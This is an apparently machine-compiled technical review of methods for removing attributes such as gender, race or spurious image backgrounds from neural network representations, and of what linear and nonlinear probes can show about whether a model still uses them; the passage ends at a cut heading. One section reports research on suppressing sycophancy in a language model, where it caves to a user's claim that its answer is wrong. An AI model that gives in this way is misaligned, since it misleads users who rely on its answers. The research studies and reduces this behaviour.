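In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six published methods that alter motion-sensor recordings to hide a person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognizable. They scored adversaries on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of guessing the most common value and 100% is the accuracy possible on unaltered recordings. For gender, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0% and 18.2%, but newly trained classifiers scored between 56.0% and 65.7%. The methods change the input data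 rather than a hidden layer, but they also rely on adversarial training.

### An encoder that no probe can fault

Fitting a new probe solves the problem of the moving opponent. Kumar and colleagues prove that adversarial removal can also fail in a way that a refitted probe may not detect. In their setting, the task features and attribute features start out separate, a linear layer combines them, and a linear readout and a linear adversary both use the result. Their theorem applies when the attribute is correlated with the task label among the examples nearest the task boundary. It shows that some encoder still depends on the attribute, gives the adversary the same accuracy as a clean encoder would, and has a larger task margin. (The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.)

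They illustrate this with a classifier for profession, where gender is the suppressed attribute. Each person has one profession feature and one gender feature, and the encoder combines them into a single score. The clean encoder uses the profession feature alone. The slanted one adds 0.8 times the profession feature to 0.6 times the gender feature. These numbers fit their picture:

| Profession, gender | Profession feature | Gender feature | Clean score | Slanted score |
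|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1, −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| −1, 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |

Both scores are positive for profession 1 and negative for profession −1, so both encoders classify profession perfectly. An adversary that predicts gender from the sign of the score is right for two of the four people with either encoder. Moving its threshold can raise this to three of four, again with either encoder. Both encoders rank the four people in the same order, so a refitted probe also does equally well on both.

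The margin is 1 for the clean encoder and 1.4 for the slanted one. Profession and gender agree for the two people closest to the boundary, so adding the gender feature moves them away from it. Training that rewards a wide margin therefore favours the slanted encoder, even though its score rises by 1.2 when only the gender feature changes from −1 to 1. Under further assumptions about the nearest examples, Kumar and colleagues prove that the full adversarial objective also favours such an encoder, because the task loss improves by more than the adversary's loss does.

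The proof depends on a frozen, neatly separated representation and on linear components, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these restrictions. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa and computed their spuriousness score for the main classifier by comparing it with a clean classifier, which was trained on data with only one attribute value. One task was to detect contradictions in MNLI, where negation words such as "nobody" are a common shortcut. Adversarial training lowered the score at every level of correlation, but the score stayed well above zero. The score didn't fall significantly for gender and race in tweets. When they started from a classifier that didn't use the attribute, adversarial training made the classifier use it.

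These results are based on the classifier's answers, so they are more direct evidence of whether it uses the attribute than a probe's results are. One weakness is that the score also rises if adversarial training damages the task features, since this too lowers accuracy on the examples where label and attribute disagree. But in a synthetic dataset, where Kumar and colleagues could change the attribute in the text, the score correlated at 0.83 with the resulting change in the prediction. They also criticize Elazar and Goldberg for treating any recoverable attribute as a failure of the method, because the classifier may not use it.

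### Whether the probes work on new people

Another objection is that the probes found patterns specific to one set of tweets. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They set aside 10,000 tweets by people who weren't in the training data, then applied the probes to other collections without refitting them. All the test sets were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

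| Test data | Gender, without and with an adversary | Age, without and with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 56.8%, 53.7% | 67.9%, 53.5% |
| 100 other Twitter users | 50.9%, 52.6% | not tested |
| Crowd-labelled Twitter users | 51.6%, 50.7% | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9%, 50.0% | 50.6%, 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4%, 49.3% | 51.0%, 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3%, 48.3% | 50.3%, 50.2% |

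On new authors from the same collection, the probes still did significantly better than chance after adversarial training, but by less than four percentage points. On other data, their accuracy was mostly close to 50%, as was that of probes fitted to models trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned accidental patterns in one sample, and that these patterns would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

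One such pattern could be the identity of individual authors, since the collection has only 436 for a probe to recognize. *TEMPER* (2026) raises the same problem in face recognition and concludes that removal protects only people the attacker has not seen. In the tweet experiments, though, new authors may not explain the whole drop, because Barrett and colleagues' replication had found less leakage to begin with, by 3.92 points for gender and 2.59 for age. They think their smaller training set may be the reason.

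Barrett and colleagues didn't test race. Elazar and Goldberg had checked it in the sentiment task with 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, and accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. This doesn't contradict the later results, because the new tweets came from the same collection and their race labels came from the same model. The check therefore rules out a leak confined to the training tweets but not one peculiar to that collection. The collection also covers 2.8 million users, which leaves less scope for recognizing individuals.

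A probe fitted to tweets may fail on hotel reviews even if the encoder represents gender there in another form. Barrett and colleagues didn't fit new probes to the reviews, so the failures on other collections don't rule this out. Their results still matter for the model's decisions, because the readout is also fixed and can't use gender consistently if its encoding changes from one collection to the next.

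### Newer removal methods

The Adversarial Scrubber, introduced in 2021 work on scrubbing demographic information, changes the encoder's training objective. Its main loss is lowest when the adversary's prediction is most uncertain, so the encoder gains nothing by making the adversary predict the opposite value. The method adds two layers, called the scrubber, between BERT and the readout. In its creators' tests on the same tweet collections, the refitted probe's advantage over chance fell from 31.2 to 8.2 points for race, from 18.5 to 0.8 for gender and from 10.1 to 4.7 for age. Task accuracy fell by 3.5 points for sentiment and hardly changed for mentions.

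Elazar and Goldberg's LSTM with five adversaries left 4.8 points for race, 4.1 for gender and 5.7 for age. These results aren't directly comparable with the scrubber's, because BERT encodes far more about both the attributes and the tasks. The scrubber removed more race information than the five adversaries, but also left more behind.

The near-perfect removal of gender also depended on the data. A second experiment used only tweets with both gender and age labels. With gender alone scrubbed, the probe's F1 score for gender (which combines precision and recall) was 64.2, compared with 48.6 in the main experiment, where guessing gives 50. Scrubbing gender and age together lowered it to 54.4.

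*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) retested the Adversarial Scrubber and four other methods with several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy any probe reached. On fine-tuned BERT, even after the best of the five methods, probes could still predict race with accuracy 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 points above chance in the sentiment task. For gender in a collection of short biographies, where the task is to predict the person's profession, the figure was 14 points. The Adversarial Scrubber therefore left race at least 13 points above chance in the sentiment task, compared with the 8.2 originally reported. The stronger probes are a likely reason for the difference, though differences in training could also contribute.

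Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, reduced recovery of the attribute to roughly chance on all three. It trains an encoder to transform a finished model's activations, without using an adversary. The encoder minimizes a statistic called HSIC, which measures whether examples with similar activations also tend to have similar attribute values. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the activations and the attribute are independent. HSIC is computed directly from each batch of examples, so the encoder can't gain by fooling a particular classifier. When Akbari and colleagues also supplied the task labels, removing race reduced task accuracy only slightly.

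Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine an HSIC penalty with a second network that must reconstruct the original activation from the cleaned one and the true attribute value. On the biographies, their method kept more information about profession than Obliviator at the same level of gender leakage. They also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the cleaned activation is exactly independent of the attribute, the method removes the attribute completely and preserves everything else. But the proof assumes that the attribute is independent of all the other information in the original activation, which isn't true of a shortcut that is correlated with the task label. Training on a limited sample also isn't guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction or exact independence, so they still check their results with nonlinear probes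 on held-out data.

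## What can be recovered after attribution penalties and debiasing losses

A successful probe conflicts with the training objective of adversarial removal, but not with that of an attribution penalty. Whether the attribute stays readable depends on the penalty's formula, the layer where it acts and whether training can change the encoder. Most of the evidence comes from Fel and colleagues, who penalized dependence on a direction inside the network and then probed the network.

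### Penalties on a hidden direction

The method starts from a direction v along which the hidden activation h moves when the attribute changes. For Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues used the difference-of-means direction. They took 64 birds, subtracted their average activation on land from their average activation on water, and scaled the result to length 1. The readout turns h into a score s, and training minimizes

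L = T + λ · (average of ν²)

where T is the task loss and ν is the attribution of the score to v. The two simplest attributions are:

Gradient: ν = v · ∇s(h)

Gradient × Input: ν = (v · ∇s(h)) × (v · h)

The first factor is the slope of the score along v. The second, v · h, is the example's coordinate along v, written *a*. The table lists all seven attributions tested. Its last column gives the average of ν² when the score is linear with weights w.

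| Penalty | Attribution ν | Average of ν² for a linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score along v | (w · v)² |
| SmoothGrad | The same slope, averaged over noisy copies of h | (w · v)² |
| Noise | Change in score after adding noise of variance σ² along v | (w · v)² × σ² |
| Gradient × Input | Slope times a | (w · v)² × average of a² |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope between coordinate 0 and a, times a | (w · v)² × average of a² |
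| Deletion | Change in score after setting a to zero | (w · v)² × average of a² |
| Shuffle | Change in score after taking a from another example | (w · v)² × 2 × variance of a |

When the activations are fixed and vary along v, every entry in the last column is zero exactly when w · v = 0, so all seven penalties impose the same condition on a linear readout. If some readout with w · v = 0 fits the labels as well as any other, all seven penalties select such a readout.

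All seven penalize the sensitivity of the score, not of the loss. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is the prediction error times the gradient of the score, so it is zero once the network fits its training labels exactly, even if the network fits them using only the background.

When Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the readout, every penalty raised worst-group accuracy above 94%, with both linear and nonlinear readouts. The background remained as decodable as before because the encoder had not changed. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) makes the same point about retraining only a network's final layer, which changes how much an attribute contributes to the output but not how well a linear probe can read it.

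The chest X-ray experiment by Fel and colleagues also used a frozen encoder. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and every training patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Penalizing the drain direction closed most of that gap, though these figures are rough because each of the four test groups had only 25 patients. Because the encoder was frozen, a probe for the drain would have scored the same before and after the penalty, so a successful probe can't show whether suppression worked in this setup.

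### Waterbirds with a trainable encoder

The result is less predictable when training can also change the encoder. Here, Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 together with a three-layer readout on the 2,066 birds whose type always matched the background. They recomputed v from the 64 paired birds every 100 training steps, but always measured the AUROC of the direction computed before training.

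| Where the penalty acts | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC of the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51.6% | not applicable |
| Last layer: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Noise | 93% or more | near 1.0 |
| Last layer: the most accurate penalties | up to 97.7% | close to chance |
| Block 9: all penalties | 85.9% to 93.8% | 0.98 to 1.0 |

Only the first three penalties in the earlier table left the background readable at the last layer. Their attributions don't contain the coordinate a.

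Suppose a is 2 for water and −2 for land, and the readout gives it a weight of 0.5. Changing the background then moves the score by 2. The Gradient penalty is 0.5² = 0.25, and the Gradient × Input penalty is 0.25 × 2² = 1. Training can bring both penalties to zero by setting the weight to zero, which leaves a unchanged and fully readable. It can also bring the Gradient × Input penalty to zero by setting a = 0 for every image, which leaves nothing to read along v. In that case, the Gradient penalty stays at 0.25.

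A pure gradient penalty can fall even when the background affects the score as much as before. If the encoder doubles a and the readout halves its weight, the background still moves the score by 2, but the Gradient penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, while Gradient × Input stays at 1. The last-layer experiment leaves little room for this rescaling because the activation is normalized, so a can't grow without limit.

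The Gradient penalty also does little to change the encoder. In a ReLU readout, the slope depends on the activation only through which units are on, so the penalty sends no training gradient back to the encoder. This holds only approximately in the experiment, where the readout used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

Fel and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the training gradient passing through a by a factor between 0 and 1, since the Gradient × Input penalty reaches the encoder mainly through a. With a small factor, the background could be read from the original direction as well as after ordinary training. Above a critical factor, the direction's AUROC dropped abruptly, and heavier penalties lowered that critical factor. They also tracked the average activation for each of the four combinations of bird and background. With the Gradient penalty, the four averages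 moved but stayed apart, whereas with Gradient × Input, the land and water averages for each type of bird merged.

In another set of DINOv2 runs with Gradient × Input, the original direction again fell to near chance, but refitted linear and nonlinear probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. With ResNet-50 in place of DINOv2, the background stayed linearly readable throughout. So the formula makes erasure possible, but how much is erased depends on the network and the training run.

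At block 9, even the penalties that contain *a* left the background readable. This may be because the readout there includes all the later transformer blocks, so training has many more ways to make the model stop using the direction without changing the encoding. But the penalties also worked less well at this layer. Gradient × Input had the lowest accuracy, 85.9%, so the model may still have been using part of what the probe read.

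### Choosing the direction

Penalizing the direction of a linear probe worked less well than penalizing the difference-of-means direction, even though the probe's direction detects the attribute best. In a comparison on frozen activations with Gradient × Input, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference-of-means direction and about 80% with the direction of a logistic-regression probe fitted to the same balanced images.

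The direction a probe uses to read an attribute differs from the direction in which the attribute moves the activation, because the probe also has to cancel other variation. Suppose changing the background moves the activation along v = (1, 0), while the probe uses u = (0.8, −0.6) to cancel noise shared by the two units. A readout with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a slope along u of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so a penalty on that slope is zero. Its slope along v is 0.6, so the background still changes the score.

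Fel and colleagues also tried directions ranging from the one that best separated the backgrounds to the one along which the activations varied most. The direction that best separated the backgrounds, chosen without regard to how much the activations varied along it, did worst, with accuracies of 61% for the linear readout and 63% for the nonlinear one. The difference of means fell within a broad range of directions that all worked about equally well.

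### How the attribute comes back along a new direction

Fel and colleagues kept the penalized direction fixed while the encoder trained, and worst-group accuracy rose. The difference-of-means direction hardly moved without a penalty, but with one it drifted away from the penalized direction because the encoder was learning to represent the background along other directions.

They explain this with a network that has a linear encoder and a linear readout. Instead of applying a penalty, they remove the chosen direction from the hidden layer, which is equivalent to a very strong penalty in this setting. In a small example, two independent inputs, t for the task feature and b for the attribute, each have mean 0 and variance 1. The label is t + b. The hidden units are h₁ = t and h₂ = b, and the output is h₁ + h₂, which equals the label.

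Removing h₂ makes the output t, so the error (output minus label) is −b. The encoder's weight from b to h₁, called m, starts at zero. The derivative of half the average squared error with respect to m is the average of −b × b, which is −1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 raises m to 0.1, and h₁ becomes t + 0.1b. The output then depends on the attribute again, through the unit that used to carry only the task feature.

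In the general case, W_b is the list of encoder weights that carry the attribute into the hidden layer, w is the readout's weights, P is the operation that removes the chosen direction, and δ is the error. Under continuous gradient descent:

dW_b/dt = −(Pw) · E(δb)

Here t is training time and E(δb) is the average product of error and attribute. The first factor, Pw, is the part of the readout that survives the removal, and it is nonzero because the readout uses it for the task features. The second factor is nonzero because the error now contains the attribute the output has lost. Both are nonzero even if no encoding of the attribute remains in the surviving directions, so regrowth starts at once. The old encoding along the removed direction gets no gradient, so it doesn't change.

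This pressure exists only while the attribute would help reduce the remaining error. In the example, the attribute always helps, because the label contains b. In Waterbirds, the type of bird is enough to predict the label, so the pressure fades as the network learns to classify the training birds without the background.

Recomputing the direction during training keeps the penalty aimed at the attribute as the model changes. With Gradient × Input at the last layer and the direction recomputed every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When the direction was recomputed every 5,000 steps, the score's dependence on the background grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped for a while after the updates.

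Frequently updating the removed direction can hide an attribute from linear probes while the network still uses it. In a small residual network, Fel and colleagues removed the attribute's current direction every K steps and kept training. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the attribute and 0.652 without it. When K was 20 or more, a linear probe could read the regrown attribute (R² of 0.90 to 0.93). Removing it again cut accuracy to about 0.50, below the 0.652 possible without the attribute, because the new encoding shared its direction with task features. When K was 10 or less, a linear probe recovered almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.99, and accuracy after another removal was still 0.80. The network was still using the attribute, in a form that depended on its product with a task feature.

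This result comes from a single run of a toy network that removed the direction outright. In the DINOv2 runs with Gradient × Input, where the penalty followed the direction as it changed, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by at most 0.02. The toy result is still a reason to fit a nonlinear probe whenever training kept updating the direction it penalized.

How much a network relies on the attribute also depends on how long it trains. If the attribute is correlated with the task features, the network first uses those features to make up for losing the attribute, and only later returns to the attribute. In a simplified version of the linear model with a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the right moment recovers 98% of the lost performance while reliance on the attribute is at 53% of its original level. Longer training restores full reliance. A model may therefore pass a test for use of the attribute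 after a short fine-tuning run but fail it after a longer one if the penalized direction stays fixed.

### Sycophancy in a language model

Fel and colleagues also applied the penalty to sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user said the answer was wrong. Sycophancy rises during direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies, even though a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data.

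One method for limiting sycophancy computes a direction from 4,706 conversations in which the model first answered correctly and then either gave in or held firm. During preference training, it penalizes the model when its preference between the two replies depends on this direction, as measured by Gradient × Input at layer 17 of 32. It recomputes the direction every 10 steps. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept the benchmark gains from this training. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

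In the probed run, the original direction's AUROC for sycophantic replies fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe's stayed at 1.0. The attribute's direction had gained a component orthogonal to the original, but this stayed smaller than the component along the original direction. This drift was similar to the one in Waterbirds, but milder.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the replies used for fitting and testing came from the same ten templates, five that gave in (such as "I stand corrected") and five that held firm. The probe read the words before the answer letter, so it could succeed by recognizing stock phrases. An untrained network might well have passed the same test. The result shows that the model still distinguishes these phrases, but not how well a probe would detect sycophancy in the model's own replies.

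To find where training had reduced sycophancy, Fel and colleagues replaced some of the transformer blocks in an ordinary preference-trained model with the same blocks from a penalized model. Swapping in five consecutive blocks ending at or just after the penalized layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction. Swapping in single blocks after that layer reproduced none. So the improvement came mainly from changes in the encoder, although the attribute was still readable from its output. These results don't support the conclusion that the readout had learned to ignore sycophancy, which the better behaviour and successful probe alone might have suggested.

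### Losses that discourage biased predictions

Debiasing losses leave the hidden layers even freer, because they act only on the model's predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov studied methods that pair the main model with a weak one. The weak model is too small, sees too little data or receives only the biased features, so it learns mostly the shortcut. Training then gives the main model less credit for examples that the weak model already gets right. One of these losses, debiased focal loss, does this with weights:

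L = −(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

Here p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct label, N is the number of examples, and γ sets the strength of debiasing. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.0025 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. If that probability is 0.2, the weight is 0.64, 256 times as much. A second method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' predictions during training. A third, confidence regularization, trains the main model to copy a teacher's predictions after they have been made less confident based on the weak model's predictions.

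The table gives some of the results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column is accuracy on sentence pairs that have this overlap but where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, so the shortcut answer, "implies", is wrong.

| Training | Compression | Accuracy on anti-biased pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, small weak model trained first | 3.6 | 63.5% |
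| Product of experts, small weak model trained jointly | 4.2 | 73.1% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model trained first | 4.8 | 75.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0% |

All eight debiased models did better than the ordinary one on the anti-biased pairs and had higher compression, which means that a probe needed less data to learn the attribute. Raising γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss also increased compression. Debiased models differed little from the ordinary one on nine other properties, such as tense and whether the subject was singular, so debiasing didn't simply make all information easier to read.

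Mendelson and Belinkov then asked whether the models with the largest gains on anti-biased data also had the most readable bias. They computed this correlation for three kinds of shortcut on up to three datasets. (SNLI is an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, and FEVER is a fact-checking dataset.)

| Shortcut | Dataset | Number of models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
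| Negation words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negation words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Word overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Word overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive. The exception is negation words on MNLI, where some models did no better on the hard test set although their compression still rose. But each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level on its own. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.754 to be significant, and the correlation for word overlap on SNLI falls just short.

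The finding that debiasing often raises compression is better supported than the claim that more robust models encode more bias, but debiasing doesn't always raise compression. For word overlap on SNLI, confidence regularization lowered compression from the ordinary model's 4.6 to 4.2, and one version of debiased focal loss lowered it to 4.1. Both models still did better than the ordinary one on anti-biased pairs, so a model can become more robust without the attribute becoming more readable.

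It is not clear why the attribute becomes easier to read. One possibility is that the losses give most weight to examples where the shortcut fails, and a model that has to treat those examples differently may benefit from recognizing the shortcut. The model would then still be using the attribute, but in a new way.

The rise in accuracy on the anti-biased pairs from 38.9% to 74.0% shows that the model follows the original shortcut less often, but not that it has stopped using word overlap. A model that had reversed the shortcut, and never answered "implies" when the words overlapped, would score 100% on these pairs, because none of them is an implication. To find out whether the model still uses overlap, one would also need its accuracy on overlapping pairs that are implications, or an intervention on the hidden layer.

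### Penalties on pixels and words

There is little evidence about the hidden layers of models trained with penalties on input attributions. Ross and colleagues tested their penalty by measuring accuracy and examining the explanations it produced. In one test, they used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. The penalty overcame this problem, but that result concerns the network's output and doesn't show whether a probe could still read the shade from the hidden layers.

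According to *TANGOS* (2023), which introduced a training method for neural networks on tabular data, earlier methods that trained on attributions had looked only at how inputs contribute to the output, not to hidden units. Fel and colleagues didn't fill this gap with their experiments, because they penalized a hidden direction they had already identified.

The chain rule gives some idea of what to expect. The slope of the score s in pixel j is

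∂s/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (∂s/∂hᵢ) × (∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ)

where hᵢ is hidden unit i. Training can make this zero through the first factor, so that the readout ignores the units that respond to the pixel, or through the second, so that no hidden unit responds to it. The terms can also cancel. A probe would find the attribute in the first case but not necessarily in the second, and the penalty doesn't favour either. So the result has to be measured for each model.

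A probe can also succeed because other inputs reveal the attribute. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of the input for sex. The output no longer depended on that input, but more than 98% of the predictions on test data stayed the same. The difference between the sexes in how often the model predicted a high income fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the model relied more on marital status and family relationship.

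Begley and colleagues examined outputs, not hidden layers. But a probe for sex could succeed on such a model even if no hidden unit responded to the sex input, because the other two inputs carry much of the same information. The model would fully satisfy the penalty, and its predictions would still differ by sex almost as much as before.

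## What a successful probe does and does not show

A successful probe can't establish that a model uses an attribute, although a failed probe can rule it out if the probe is at least as powerful as the readout and receives all of the readout's inputs.

### What a failed probe rules out

Suppose the readout receives nothing but the hidden activation. If its output were related to the attribute, anyone could run the readout, look at the output and guess the attribute better than the baseline. But the readout followed by a guess is itself a way of reading the activation. So if no reader at least that powerful can recover the attribute, the output can't be related to it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, write this as a ratio, for questions whose correct answer V appears in the prompt:

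η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

H is the hidden activation, Y is the model's answer and I is mutual information. Later computation can't add information about V, so η lies between 0 and 1. If H holds no information about V, neither does Y, but even when H holds a lot, η can be anything from 0 to 1.

If a model's output depends only weakly on an attribute, a probe's accuracy on a small test set can be indistinguishable from chance. Suppose an attribute with two equally common values decides the output for 1% of examples and has no effect on the rest. A probe that picks up only this dependence would be right 50.5% of the time. The word-overlap experiment on BERT used 464 test examples, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points at 50% accuracy, so the half-point gain would be too small to detect.

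A failed probe is also better evidence about how a model treats groups than about how it treats individuals. Suppose a layer stores one number, h = a·b, where a is the attribute, either 1 or −1, and b is another property that is equally often 1 and −1 in each group. The model accepts applicants with h = 1. It accepts half of each group, and h alone gives no information about a. Yet changing a alone would reverse the decision for every applicant, so the model uses the attribute. A probe fitted only to applicants with b = 1 would detect a, because h equals a for those applicants.

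### Why success doesn't show use

Karim and colleagues' own experiment shows how low the ratio can fall. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned values to two keys, such as "apple" and "banana", followed by filler text and a question about the first key's value. They then fitted a linear probe to the model's final layer on the trials where it chose a wrong value. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

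When a probe reads the correct answer from the final hidden state but the model answers wrongly, the model's scores for the possible answers may still contain the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Let the correct class Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final hidden state store Z, and let the scores for classes 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks class 0 and is wrong whenever Z = 1. A probe of the hidden state and a probe of the two scores are both right on every one of those errors. The information is lost only when the model picks the higher score.

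They looked for this in Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout training. On 193 errors the model made at the last checkpoint, a classifier trained on the final hidden state found the right answer 14.0% of the time, and one trained on the model's scores for the 25 candidate answers found it 18.1% of the time. The classifiers gave no evidence that the hidden state held more information about the right answer than the scores did, although each had only 20 training examples per answer.

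Whether a model uses a suppressed attribute can therefore depend on what counts as its output. A lender's accept-or-reject decisions may be unrelated to race even though the scores behind them vary with it. This variation does no harm if only the decisions are used, but it would affect applicants if someone ranked them by score.

A probe can also predict a model's behaviour from a layer that does not cause that behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a probe that predicts from one layer whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the probed layer and the refusal. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether changing the probed layer would change the refusal.

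### Why an unused attribute stays decodable

Ordinary training changes the encoder only where this reduces the loss. In the earlier example with two hidden units and readout weights (1, 0), the derivative of the loss with respect to x₂ is its derivative with respect to the score multiplied by x₂'s readout weight, which is zero. The loss therefore doesn't push the encoder to delete x₂ or to keep it. A general penalty on large weights could slowly shrink an unused encoding, but no part of ordinary training specifically targets it.

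Many networks also have residual connections, where each block adds its output to its input: h′ = h + f(h). If h contains a component c that encodes the attribute, h′ contains it too, unless the block's output includes −c. A block would have to learn to produce −c, and training encourages that only if it lowers the loss.

Much of what probes find was already in the model before the training being studied. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on MNLI in two ways. In one training set, every sentence had the same value of a property (all were in the past tense, for instance), so the property couldn't help with the task. The other was a sample of ordinary MNLI data of the same size. They then fitted a small nonlinear probe for the property. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of the encoders, where guessing scores 50%.

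| Property | Pretrained word vectors: property varied, constant | Random word vectors: property varied, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9%, 82.8% | 63.8%, 63.1% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5%, 78.8% | 68.5%, 69.1% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1%, 75.5% | 63.9%, 63.8% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. The largest drop across the four encoders with pretrained word vectors was 2.6 points. Replacing those vectors with random ones made a large difference, so most of the readable information came from the vectors rather than the task.

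These results show that a property can be readable without having been useful in training, but not that the model ignores it. A network trained only on past-tense text has had no reason to learn to ignore tense, and its answers might well change if it were given text in the present tense.

Ravichander and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment, where they trained a network to detect whether two strings began with the same letter and inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The presence of the c varied during training but was useless for the task. A probe still detected it well above chance. When they shrank the hidden layer, from as many as 600 units to as few as 10, task accuracy held steady but the probe did worse. So a network with a large enough hidden layer keeps information that is useless for its task, and shrinking the layer reduces how much it keeps.

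An attribute also stays readable if it is correlated with something the task needs, because the model can't discard the attribute without losing some of the information it uses. In the income model, for example, sex was correlated with marital status.

Finally, a probe can read directions to which the rest of the network hardly responds. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the outputs of four language models respond to small movements of a hidden activation in every direction. If λᵢ is the sensitivity along the i-th direction, they count the effective number of sensitive directions as:

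(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective number of sensitive directions equals k if k directions are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect. Its median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. The sensitive directions vary with context, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

### Readable but inert parts of trained networks

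Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with intervention in a vision transformer that counts objects. The network cuts an image into patches and keeps an activation for each, plus one for an extra "CLS" token that collects information about the whole image. They trained it on pictures of one to ten black shapes until it made no errors. To intervene, they copied activations from one image's run into another's, a method called activation patching, and checked whether the predicted count moved toward the source image's count.

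In the final layers, a linear probe read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from another image did not change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet the same intervention could change the prediction. For instance, copying the activation of one square from an image with two objects to the same square in an image where that square was the only object raised the predicted count from 1 to 2. A probe could already read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but replacing that token's activation had the expected effect only in the final layers.

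The patches are expected to be inert at the last layer, because a standard vision transformer classifies from the CLS token and no later computation uses them. The middle-layer results don't contradict the rule that a model can't use information that no readout can recover, although they appear to. The probe was weaker than the model's own readout because it was linear and used one patch, while the later layers are nonlinear and use all of them. Huang and Chang also had only 750 training images for activations with 768 dimensions, so the probe may have missed information that a better-trained one would find.

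In the bracket experiment from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, deleting the directions for nesting depth and distance had little effect. The network does, however, need to find the most recent bracket still open when another closes. Its second attention step, which lets one position draw information from others, places almost all its weight on that open bracket. Blocking the link between the two brackets lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link.

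The contrast between the deletions and the blocked link does not clearly show that the network ignores the depth and distance directions. The blocked link carries the type of the open bracket, which is the answer, so blocking it should ruin the network's predictions. And when the researchers intervened on the quantities from which the network computes its attention, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where it attends. The network therefore probably uses those directions by a route that the deletions didn't test.

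*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B raised a probe's toxicity score and which raised the probability of the next token. Removing the features that raised only the probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing those that raised only the token's probability changed the token every time and left the average score at 101.8. Removing the features that raised both lowered the score by 66 points and changed the token in 38% of cases. So some of the features that make toxicity readable affect the next token and others don't, and the probe's accuracy can't distinguish between them.

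### Readable before steerable

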